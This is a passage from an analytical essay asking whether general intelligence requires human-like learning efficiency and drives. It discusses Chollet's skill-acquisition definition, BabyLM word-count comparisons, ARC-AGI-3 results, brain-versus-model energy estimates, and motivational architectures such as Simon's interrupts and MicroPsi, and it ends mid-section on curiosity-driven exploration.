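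This evidence is the right kind because it goes beyond whether the answers match. But as Block's Martians show, a different process can still be intelligent. The more damaging finding is the misplaced confidence, which would be a fault in a person too. Both criticisms are about how the models judge, rather than the resources they use.

### Chollet's definition

A better case for premise 1 comes from learning. Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task as far as they like, either by building in the knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. High skill may then say more about the developers' effort than about the system's ability to cope with anything new. He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, the rate at which a learner turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. Simplified, its score on one task is

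skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over the ways training could go and over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight on tasks people value. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

Priors are the share of that program that the learner starts with. In people, they include innate assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a learner is barely penalized for knowing a lot about other things.

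Experience is the relevant information a learner receives in training that is new to it at the time. Examples that only repeat what it has already learned do not count as experience.

Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task goes beyond the training. For example, a learner might see two labelled points on a line, "no" at −0.75 and "yes" at 0.15. One of the shortest rules that fits them is "yes if above zero", but this rule fails if a new point at −0.1 is also "yes". A learner that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. If the shortest rule from training still works on the task, the difficulty is 0, and the learner gets no credit however well it performs.

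Suppose two people, Mira and Tom, learn a new board game. The shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, so their priors are 0.2. The generalization difficulty is 0.5, and both reach the same standard, which counts as a skill of 1. Mira absorbs each lesson the first time, and her experience adds up to 800 bits, or 0.8. Tom has to hear most lessons several times. The repeats count toward his experience because he hasn't yet absorbed what they contain, so his total is 3,800 bits, or 3.8.

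Mira: 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5

Tom: 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125

Mira and Tom play equally well, but her score is four times his. If she sat through his extra lessons, her score would stay the same, because the lessons would contain nothing new to her.

By Chollet's definition, Block's machine scores about zero because it starts with every answer, which leaves almost no generalization difficulty. The definition therefore supports Block's conclusion that the machine isn't intelligent, without relying on the size of its lookup table.

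Chollet's definition separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which performs the task. In his example of a network that learns to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is its product. A language model with fixed weights looks like a product too, but if it can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its input, it is also a learner and could be scored as one on that task. If the task really is unfamiliar, little of the model's enormous training would be relevant, so that training would lower its score very little.

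How much this supports premise 1 depends on how seriously one takes the definition. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts it and agrees that carrying out a complex skill doesn't by itself make an agent particularly intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is more cautious. A speaker in its dialogue section doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. But a manifestation of intelligence needn't be a requirement for it. Solving crosswords quickly is also a manifestation of intelligence, and many intelligent people can't do it.

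Chollet says his definition is meant to be useful for research, not to be the "one true" definition. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, so his formula sets no threshold for it, even at the human level. He also assumes that the system is trying to produce skilled programs and doesn't model why. His definition therefore supports a link between intelligence and efficiency without involving drives.

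### The chess master

In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues compare a player who took ten years to master chess with one who took one year, and say that both are equally good. Language models need far more data than children do, but Chen and colleagues think that learning less efficiently doesn't necessarily make a system less intelligent.

Real players differ in this way. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* describes two theories according to which mastery takes at least ten years or 10,000 hours of deliberate practice, and studies an exceptional young player who had spent little time studying alone. Chen and colleagues are surely right that such differences don't affect who is the better player now, so anyone picking a team for a match would look at current strength.

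But chess is a single skill. If the two masters both take up an unfamiliar game, the one who learned chess in a year will probably learn it faster, though perhaps she just had better teachers. We couldn't predict this from their equal strength at chess. Having a skill is different from being able to acquire new ones, and general intelligence seems to involve both. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova says that having many facts in one's head was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet, but that people now increasingly value the ability to handle new problems.

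In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) thinks AI systems have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and doubts that they have become much better at learning from each example. If Patel is right, a newer model could have many more skills than an older one without being much better at acquiring them.

Chen and colleagues would find it hard to ignore efficiency, because their own definition of intelligence covers almost everything that people can do by thinking. People can listen to ten minutes of rules and then play a passable game, or pick up a new office's procedures in a week and adjust when a colleague changes the plan. A system that could do any of these only after a million examples would lack an ability that people use every day, however many skills it already had.

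Their reply still works against a different complaint, that a machine isn't intelligent because its training took so much data. If a model can now learn new games as quickly as people do, it has that ability however much text its developers used to train it. Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the gap in data is too large to dismiss. She thinks a baby recognises patterns, whereas a language model learns through the sheer amount of data. David Duffy asks in reply whether learning from less data means that the processes can't be compared, and Joshua Harris considers it strong evidence that they can't. It may well be evidence of a different process, but researchers can test directly whether that process can cope with unfamiliar tasks. If it can, the amount of training data is a poor reason to deny that the model is intelligent.

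### The weakest version of premise 1

Some efficiency does seem necessary. Every unfamiliar task comes with a limited number of examples, attempts and hours. A system that needed unlimited amounts of these could never learn anything new, and its competence would end where its preparation did. The weakest version of premise 1 that survives is therefore this:

A generally intelligent system can learn many kinds of unfamiliar task from the data, attempts and time that those tasks allow.

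This version doesn't limit the energy the system uses or the data used in its original training, and it doesn't require the system to match people. If a task allows a thousand attempts and a person needs five, a machine that needs 500 can still do the task. AIXI would meet the condition for data but not for time.

The argument against data-processing systems works only if general intelligence requires roughly human efficiency, so this version is too weak to support it. A defender would have to show that a large share of important tasks leave so little room for error that only a learner about as efficient as a person could do them. Tasks that people set for one another are the best candidates, because teachers and employers allow roughly as much explanation and practice as a human learner needs.

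## How efficiently people learn and think, compared with machines

The gap between human and machine efficiency depends on the resource. Language models still need vastly more text than children do, but the best models are catching up with people on some unfamiliar games. They can also answer a short question using less energy than a person would use to write the answer.

### Words heard and words read

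Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That comes to under 100 million words by age 13. Other estimates are higher. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the total for an average college-aged person at about 350 million.

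*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) converts the training data of several models into years of human listening, assuming that a person hears 30,000 words a day and that a token is roughly a word.

| Model | Training text | Years of human listening |
|---|---|---|
| A model on a child-sized budget | 100 million tokens | 9 |
| BERT (2018) | 3.5 billion tokens | 320 |
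| GPT-2 (2019) | 8 billion tokens | 730 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3b (2024) | 9 trillion tokens | about 820,000 |

Compared with a 13-year-old's 100 million words, the last model received

9 trillion ÷ 100 million = 90,000 times as much.

If the person had heard 350 million words, the ratio would still be about 26,000. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives ranges of 10^7 to 10^8 words for young children and 10^12 to 10^13 for many modern models, so the ratio could be anywhere from ten thousand to a million.

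These figures show how much text each learner received, which may be more than it needed. The model also learned a good deal of chemistry, law and programming from its nine trillion tokens that most 13-year-olds don't know. A fairer test is to give a model only as many words as a child receives and see what it learns.

### Models on a child's ration

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The first official collection of text was mostly transcribed speech, such as film subtitles and recorded conversations, with some children's books and encyclopedia articles. Only about 5% was speech addressed to children, because researchers have transcribed so little of it.

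The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, like "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared several years of results. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and pooling the answers of 20 adults raises this to 96%. Children have roughly adult grammar by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

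A model trained on about as many words as a child encounters can therefore get most of the way to human performance on this test. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning entries in the competition's first round outscored Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words, on the organisers' tests. Models probably need so much data partly because of how developers usually train them. But those winners learned by filling in missing words using the words on both sides, as GPT-BERT did in part. The best model that learned only by predicting the next word, as chatbots initially do, scored 75% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words.

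Models do worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. Moving the first auxiliary verb instead would give "Is the dog that barking can swim?", a mistake that children hardly seem to consider. On PoSH-Bench, which tests constructions of this kind, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Bazin and colleagues add that such models were barely better than chance at forming questions, even when trained on more text.

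Knowledge of the world is harder still. EWoK tests everyday knowledge by checking whether a model prefers a plausible statement to an implausible one, so guessing would score 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score in the 100-million-word track in 2026 was 59.5%. Feng and colleagues used only speech that real children heard, transcribed from cameras that recorded their daily lives in 20 English-speaking families. They trained a separate model on each family's speech and another on all the families together. The combined model scored 67% on a simple grammar test but 50% on EWoK. Its training data was about 2.8 million tokens, less than many children hear in a year, so a low score isn't surprising. The difference between the two tests also makes sense, because toddlers learn that cups fall by dropping them, and parents rarely say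 so.

The third round ended in November 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, but all of them scored below people on GLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tasks. In the 100-million-word track, the winning entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, while the organisers' own model, which reused the previous year's winning design, reached 63.0. In one workshop paper, models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer.

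The fourth round, which ends with a workshop in Budapest in late October 2026, has a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar scores by early May were 80.75% in English, 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese, so the earlier results don't seem to depend on anything peculiar to English. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes a model that led the track when its developers submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. But the model's training text had been summarised and translated by a larger language model, which was itself trained on far more language than any child hears. The score is therefore a poor guide to what can be learned from the amount a child hears.

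Another problem is that models can read the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the rules have limited them to about ten passes, which still lets a model in the larger track process a billion words. The organisers once defended repetition by arguing that people can learn from their memories of what they heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified this assumption, and that a child hears each sentence once. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) concede in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that hundreds of repetitions would be unrealistic, which is one reason for the limit.

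### Word learning that speeds up

Children might do better because they get better at learning over time. In August 2026 the psychologist Michael Frank published a test of this idea, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. He used checklists on which parents had marked the words their child could say. The checklists covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, with at least three per child.

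Earlier researchers had pictured each word as a bucket. Whenever the child hears the word, a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Frank's model lets the drops get bigger as the child grows. Simplified, it is

odds that a child says a word = c × (age)^κ

where c depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. If κ is greater than 1, later experience counts for more.

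Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five groups of children. Suppose a child has a 50% chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. At 22 months the child is 10% older, so with κ at 1, the odds rise from 1 to 1.1, a 52% chance. With κ at 10.6, they rise to 1.1^10.6, or about 2.75, a 73% chance.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly each word became predictable. The exponents clustered around 1, which means learning didn't accelerate. Because these models went through the text many times, he also trained separate models on between half a million and 24 million words. Learning didn't accelerate across these models either. Each increase in data removed about the same proportion of the remaining error, whereas children learned more from new experience as they grew older.

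Frank suggests this might explain the data gap. Older children have better memories and process speech faster. They can also use the words and grammar they already know to guess what a new word means. If someone says "the ibex is eating grass", a child who knows the other words can tell that an ibex is probably an animal.

The size of the exponent is uncertain. The checklists record what children say, so part of the steep rise could come from children getting better at speaking. A one-year-old may understand "spoon" for months before being able to pronounce it. The study also fits curves to observations rather than running an experiment, so it can't identify the cause, and its language models were small. But if Frank is right, much of children's advantage could come from memory, speed and inference. Those explanations don't require emotions or drives, although reward signals may also contribute.

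### What the word count leaves out

Evolution gave children a head start in learning language. Ziv and colleagues describe the view, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, that people are born preferring rules based on sentence structure to rules based on word order. This would explain why children move the right verb in the question about the dog. On this view, counting only the words a child hears leaves out a lot of learning that happened through evolution, over many generations before the child was born.

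Evolution can't have supplied anything like a training corpus, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can take one of four values and so carries two bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.

Nine trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 36 terabytes, nearly 50,000 times as much data as the human genome holds. The genome also contains no English vocabulary, but it can contain instructions for building a brain that learns well. Such instructions are more like an engineer's design for a network than like the text the network reads. In Chollet's terms, children would have better priors.

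If inborn assumptions about grammar make children efficient learners, their efficiency doesn't have to come from wanting anything. But drives are inborn too, and evolution could have supplied both. The BabyLM results don't settle how much inborn grammar contributes to children's efficiency. Bazin and colleagues think the results show neither that a learner without it could learn language from the data a child gets, nor that it couldn't.

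Children also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

That is about three times the 36 terabytes of text. By this count, a child has received more data than the model, and the gap of 90,000 disappears.

LeCun's calculation is a good reason to specify words when saying that children learn "from less data", but it is less convincing as an explanation of how they learn language. Most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and children born blind learn to speak fluently. Pictures also haven't helped small language models much so far. Gul and colleagues dropped the separate track for models that learn from images partly because no entry had beaten the organisers' own models. That may be a limitation of the methods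 and of the picture data the organisers supplied. A captioned photograph doesn't provide everything a child gets when a parent points at a dog and says "dog" while the child is looking at it.

A third omitted point favours the machine. Once trained, a large language model can learn from its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If a user writes that a "blicket" is a spoon with a hole in it, the model can use the word properly in its next sentence. Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability didn't develop reliably in BabyLM models, and they cite evidence that the internal mechanism for it appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 30,000 words a day, that is about 230 to 460 years of listening. So a model may need an enormous amount of text before it can learn quickly, and how quickly it learns can be tested only with an unfamiliar task.

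### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test of this kind in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* is a set of small games on a coloured grid. The player isn't told the goal or what the controls do. For example, pressing a key might move a block, and touching a yellow square with the block might open a door. The player has to try things, notice what changes, work out what counts as winning, and use that knowledge on later levels.

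People can solve all the games. A machine is scored on action efficiency, which is how many actions it takes compared with people. If people finish a level in 20 moves and a program takes 400, the program gets little credit for finishing.

When the test came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper of April 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. These gains, made within six months, are reason to doubt that the first score reflected a permanent limit.

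On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that turn a model into an agent. The standard harness, which the foundation uses for comparisons, treats every company's model the same way. The other uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it when it chooses a move. Managing context matters in a long game because the player needs to remember, for example, that a yellow square opened a door 300 moves earlier.

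The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, since the other companies' models didn't have OpenAI's features. The 99.9% score is also relevant to whether a machine can learn these games about as efficiently as people. People use their own memories when they play, and it is reasonable to count a machine's memory system as part of the machine. The 99.9% would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had designed those features around this sort of game, and stronger evidence if they also helped with other tasks, such as learning to use unfamiliar accounting software.

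Chollet's worry that heavy training can produce skill without general ability applies here too. If developers train a model on thousands of similar games, its low number of moves is weaker evidence of how it would cope with something really new. People also have relevant experience, and many have played video games for years.

The score doesn't include the computation between moves either. A model may write thousands of tokens before pressing a key, which matters only when there is a deadline.

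Even so, these results make it much harder to argue that machines can't learn efficiently. Defenders of the argument against data-processing systems now have to say either that the games are too narrow or that GPT-6 Astra has the relevant kind of motivational architecture. The first reply has some merit, because the games are short and mistakes in them are harmless, while learning a new job can take weeks and a bad guess may lose a customer.

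### Energy and computation

An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. Over 13 years that comes to

20 watts × 24 hours × 365.25 days × 13 ≈ 2.3 million watt-hours, or 2.3 megawatt-hours (MWh).

This is a rough figure, partly because a young child's brain can use more energy than an adult's.

Companies rarely publish the energy used to train their newest models. Meta did publish enough to estimate it for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. It used 30.84 million hours of work on chips that each draw up to 700 watts:

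30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts ≈ 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, or 21,600 MWh

That is about 9,500 times the energy of the 13-year-old's brain, not counting cooling and the rest of the data centre. But one trained model can serve millions of users, and developers can copy its weights to another computer in minutes, whereas each person has to be taught individually. If 9,500 people each need to learn something from scratch, their brains together use about as much energy as the training run did, and the brains of a million people use about 100 times as much.

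Answering a question takes far less. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. The figure includes idle machines and data-centre overheads, but not training. It equals 864 joules, which would power a brain for

864 ÷ 20 ≈ 43 seconds.

If someone spends five minutes writing a reply to the same question, their brain uses about 1.7 watt-hours, or seven times as much as the median prompt. Spread over 100 billion prompts, Llama's training energy would add about 0.2 watt-hours to each one, which would still leave the brain using more. But the median prompt is short. A coding agent that works for an hour may use as much energy as hundreds of such prompts, in which case a programmer's brain might use less energy to do the same job.

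Computation is harder to compare, because nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs. In his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 calculations a second was more likely than not to be enough, but that the true figure could be 100 times higher or lower. Thirteen years is about 4.1 × 10^8 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure the brain performs about 4 × 10^23 calculations in that time. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25, roughly 90 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the two totals would be about equal. Gul and colleagues decided not to limit computation in BabyLM partly because, by some estimates, the entries are unlikely to use more than a child's brain does.

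People therefore need far fewer words to learn than language models do. Their advantage in computation is much smaller, if it exists at all, and their advantage in energy depends on how many people use the model.

### Ten bits a second

People also act slowly. Zheng and Meister (2025) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

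The same method gives similar results for different activities. In blindfold Rubik's cube competitions, a player studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, and specifying one takes about 65 bits. A player who memorises it in 5.5 seconds therefore takes in about 12 bits a second. The light receptors in one eye gather over a billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times as much as the player acts on.

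The estimate weakens LeCun's argument about vision. If people can use only a tiny fraction of what their senses collect, most of those 10^14 bytes may have taught the child very little. The estimate does not imply that the whole brain processes only 10 bits a second. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) argue in *Nature Neuroscience* that the figure covers deliberate tasks and leaves out the constant adjustments of posture and grip that keep someone upright while carrying a tray. Zheng and Meister's measure also depends on what counts as a different action. Two typists who hit the same keys get the same score, even if they move their fingers differently.

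A language model writes faster than any typist. If it produces 100 tokens a second at four characters each, the same calculation gives about 400 bits a second. But writing fast doesn't necessarily mean learning efficiently. People may even need to learn efficiently because they take in information so slowly. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day would have acquired only about 340 megabytes by age 13, and so would have to choose well what to attend to and make good use of it.

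### Do more intelligent people use less energy?

If intelligence and efficiency are the same thing, more intelligent people might use less energy to think. Richard Haier and colleagues proposed something like this, which became known as the neural efficiency hypothesis, after a small experiment in 1988. Eight volunteers solved abstract visual puzzles after an injection of radioactive sugar, and a scanner showed how much sugar each part of the brain had used. Those who solved more puzzles tended to use less sugar. Haier's group later found that after several weeks of practicing the computer game Tetris, people played much better while their brains used less sugar.

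Later findings were mixed. Neubauer and Fink's 2009 review, *Intelligence and neural efficiency*, found that more intelligent people show less brain activity mainly on easy and moderately difficult tasks, and most often in frontal regions. On hard tasks, they can show more. Basten, Hilger and Fiebach (2015), in *Where smart brains are different*, combined the results of many imaging studies. Activity rose with intelligence in some regions and fell in others, so they found little support for a general rule that intelligent brains are less active.

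The hypothesis compares people with one another, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about machines. It also concerns energy efficiency, the least promising kind to include in a definition of intelligence. A strong student may put little effort into easy homework and then work harder than everyone else on the last problem, because only she can see how to start it.

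## What a motivational architecture is and how it can save data and computation

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that language models are trained on. If premise 2 is right, this may be because drives and emotions make people efficient. Güss and Dörner (2017) argue in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition* that human intelligence is strong because motives, feelings and thinking influence one another, and that this sets people apart from AI. Whether they are right depends on what drives and emotions do for a learner, and on whether something simpler could do the same.

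### The levels of motivation

People use the word "motivation" for several things, and a machine can have some of them without the others. One example is a delivery robot that its makers trained by trial and error.

- Its training objective is the quantity that the training program adjusted it to improve, such as its average score per trip. The finished robot need not represent this quantity anywhere.
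- A reward is a single score, such as 1 for a parcel that arrives.
- A value function estimates, partway through a trip, how much reward will follow. The estimate is high when the parcel is on board and the road is clear.
- A represented goal is a description, inside the robot, of a state to bring about, such as "parcel at number 12". The robot compares it with the present state to choose its next move.
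- A drive is a standing need that keeps producing goals. If a low battery makes the robot look for a charger whatever else it is doing, it has something like hunger.
- An emotion changes how the whole system works for a while. After a near miss, the robot might slow down, check its cameras more often and postpone everything except getting home.
- Caring about an outcome means that the outcome is good or bad for the robot itself. There is no accepted test for this.

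The value function has an exact definition:

V(s) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …), starting from state s

Here r₁ is the reward from the next step, r₂ the reward from the step after that, and so on. The average covers all the ways things could go from there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is certain to earn a reward of 1 on the third step, the value is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If the robot has a 50% chance of dropping the parcel first, the value is about 0.41.

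Reward and value can differ. In chess, only the result earns a reward, so a player who loses the queen on move 12 has lost no reward yet, but the value of the position has dropped sharply.

| Level | Thermostat | Chess engine | Base model | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | None | Accurate judgments of positions, if it was trained | Predicting the next token | High average reward |
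| Reward | None | Often the results of practice games | None | A score for each attempt, during training |
| Value function | None | Yes, its score for a position | None built in | Sometimes, as a training aid |
| Represented goal | A target temperature, at most | Checkmate | Those of the people and characters it imitates | The user's task |
| Drive | None | None | None built in | None built in |
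| Emotion | None | None | None built in | None built in |
| Caring | No | No | No accepted test | No accepted test |

The thermostat's target resembles a drive because it is permanent and starts and stops the heating, but it never produces a new goal. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal, whereas a hungry person with an empty fridge goes to the shop.

The chess engine is more relevant to premise 2. It has an excellent value function but no drives, so in at least one narrow field, a machine can evaluate how well things are going without needing anything.

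### Emotion as an interruption

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, gave an early account of what emotions might do for a thinking system. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human thinking, unlike computer programs, is bound up with feelings and serves many motives at once. Simon agreed that existing programs had neither feature, but tried to show how an information processor could have both.

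Simon assumed that the brain can do only one demanding thing at a time and that it organises its work as goals within goals. For example, to walk to the 1400 block, a person repeatedly walks the length of a block and crosses an intersection, taking steps with the left and right foot to walk each block. Such a system needs rules for when to stop working on a goal, and Simon lists four. It can stop when it has reached the goal, when the result is good enough, when it has used up a certain amount of time, or when every method in a set has failed. He calls the last two impatience and discouragement. Both save computation, because without them a system could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist.

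The same system can handle several motives. It can queue them, so that a person who gets hungry while writing a letter finishes the letter and then eats. It can also combine them into one goal with several conditions. For example, a gentleman may want a dinner that he obtains legally and eats with a knife and fork while wearing a dinner jacket. Simon concludes that none of this requires a special mechanism for emotion.

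A queue fails when something can't wait. If a car comes round the corner, a person who first finishes the letter in their head could be killed. The system therefore needs a process that watches for trouble almost continuously and can interrupt whatever else is going on. Simon thinks three kinds of signal can trigger an interruption: sudden events outside, such as a loud noise; bodily needs, such as thirst; and memories that cause anxiety. He thinks much of what people call emotional behaviour is this kind of interruption.

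An interrupt saves effort because the rest of the system doesn't have to keep checking for danger. Watching for a few warning signs takes much less computation than reconsidering every goal ten times a second. But if the alarm keeps sounding, it also interrupts the response to the alarm, and the person can't do anything organised.

This account does not depend on the feeling of fear. Simon assumes that feelings come from the body's arousal, and largely sets them aside to concentrate on how new goals replace old ones. Although he was writing about people rather than computers, he mentions a program that already had a simple interrupt, a model of rote learning that stopped memorising one syllable when the next one appeared. He also admits that his theory probably doesn't explain why music moves people. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a theory in the same tradition that links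 emotions to interruptions and conflicts among a person's goals.

Simon also thinks that people and animals need to find out the results of what they do in order to learn, but don't need reward or punishment as such. In his view, motivation matters because it directs their attention. A hungry rat in a maze learns the way to the food, and it can also learn where it gets an electric shock, because the shock interrupts its search for food. If this is right, drives help a learner mainly by selecting what it learns from.

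### An architecture with drives

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner made motivation central to his model of the mind. *PSI* (2013) describes his theory as a formal architecture in which perception, memory, planning and action serve five basic human needs. Joscha Bach developed the theory into a computer architecture called MicroPsi.

Each need in MicroPsi works like a tank that slowly empties. As the level falls, the need sends out a stronger signal, called an urge. In one version of the model,

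urge = weight × (1 − level)²

where the level runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full) and the weight reflects how important the need is to this particular agent. Suppose an agent's water tank is at 0.3 and its need to explore is at 0.5, with equal weights of 1. The urge to drink is 0.49 and the urge to explore is 0.25, so it heads for a spring.

According to *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, a change toward a need's target produces a pleasure signal, and a change away from it produces a displeasure signal. The agent uses these signals to connect urges with the situations that satisfy or frustrate them. For example, after the agent has drunk at a spring a few times, thirst brings the spring to mind, so the agent doesn't have to search through everything it knows about rocks and trees.

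The agent would waste a lot of time walking back and forth if it always followed its largest urge. It would leave the spring when its water tank was just over half full, walk off to explore, and turn back as soon as thirst was the largest urge again. MicroPsi therefore gives the current goal an advantage over the others. It also makes the agent process less detail when a goal is urgent, so that it responds faster, and more when there is plenty of time. *A Framework for Emergent Emotions, Based on Motivation and Cognitive Modulators* (Bach, 2012) treats emotion and goal-seeking as results of settings like these, so the architecture has no separate part for anger or joy.

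MicroPsi shows well how drives could direct thinking, but it is weak evidence that thinking needs them. The series editor of *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, a book on the theory, calls its models theoretical explorations and says nobody is presenting them as validated models of human cognition. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014), in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, point out that MicroPsi's needs are all hard-wired, and that most established architectures of this kind concentrate on higher mental functions and leave out where goals come from. MicroPsi is also a program, so if its drives are the right sort, Güss and Dörner's contrast is with AI systems that lack drives, not with machines in general.

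### Choosing what to learn from

Suppose a potter wants to know the temperature at which a new glaze melts, and knows only that it is somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees. She fires a test piece at 512. If the glaze melts, the answer is at or below 512, so she tries 256 next, and if it doesn't, she tries 768. Each firing halves the remaining range:

1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

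After ten firings she knows the answer to within one degree.

Now suppose that her apprentice can't choose the temperatures and has only a pile of records from firings at random temperatures. The apprentice looks for the hottest firing that failed and the coolest that worked, and knows that the answer lies in the gap between them. With n random records, the average gap between neighbouring temperatures is about 1/n of the range. But the gap that contains the melting point averages about 2/n, because the melting point is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. To narrow it down to one part in 1,024, the apprentice needs

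2/n = 1/1,024, so n ≈ 2,000 records.

By choosing her tests, the potter uses data about 200 times more efficiently than the apprentice. Her advantage grows with the precision she needs. To reach a precision of one part in a million, she would need 20 firings, while the apprentice would need about 2 million records.

Few real problems are as convenient as the potter's, where there is a single threshold and every firing gives a correct result. If her kiln's thermometer were unreliable, she would have to repeat tests, and someone studying earthquakes can't choose their size. If the potter writes down her ten firings, an apprentice can read the record and reach the same conclusion without choosing any tests. Language models learn partly from text like this, which describes experiments that scientists and engineers chose.

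Curiosity and purpose could make a child efficient in this way. A toddler who asks "What's that?" is choosing her next example, and she usually asks about something she doesn't know. But a program of a few lines can follow the potter's rule of testing the middle of the remaining temperature range without wanting to know anything about glazes, provided somebody has decided that the melting point is worth finding.

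### Giving up on bad options early

A planner can save computation in a similar way. Suppose a task takes six steps and there are ten options at each step. A planner that considers every possible plan has to examine

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,000 endings.

Another planner uses a value function to judge how promising each partial plan looks, and keeps only the best two at each step. It evaluates 10 options at the first step and 2 × 10 = 20 at each of the other five:

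10 + (5 × 20) = 110 evaluations

That is about 9,000 times less work. For a task with 20 steps, the full search has 10^20 endings, which would take about 3,200 years to check at a billion per second. The planner that prunes needs 390 evaluations.

The planner may discard the right plan. In chess, the only winning move may be a sacrifice that looks terrible for the next three moves, and a planner that keeps only its top two options will discard it if it ranks third. Suppose the value function keeps the right plan in the top two 90% of the time at each step, and that its mistakes at different steps are independent. The right plan then has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of surviving all six steps. With 99% accuracy, this rises to about 94%. Keeping the best five plans at each step would also help, but it would take 260 evaluations.

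Emotions may prune people's options. For example, someone who dreads flying plans a holiday without looking at flights, which saves an evening of searching but may make them miss the best trip. The dread works as a low value assigned to flying before any calculation, and a chess engine gets the same benefit from a numerical score.

### Curiosity, and agents that watch static

Unlike the potter, an agent in an unfamiliar place often doesn't know what it wants to find out, and it may have to do many things right before it gets any reward. If a door opens only after the right sequence of ten moves, with four options for each move, an agent that moves at random needs about a million tries on average. Engineers can help by rewarding the agent for exploring along the way.

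One way to motivate an agent is to reward it for surprise, meaning errors in predicting what happens next. This often, but not always, leads it to new things. Suppose the agent can visit three rooms. One has a clock it already understands, one has a television showing random static, and one has a lock it can learn to work. The table gives its prediction error on three visits to each room.

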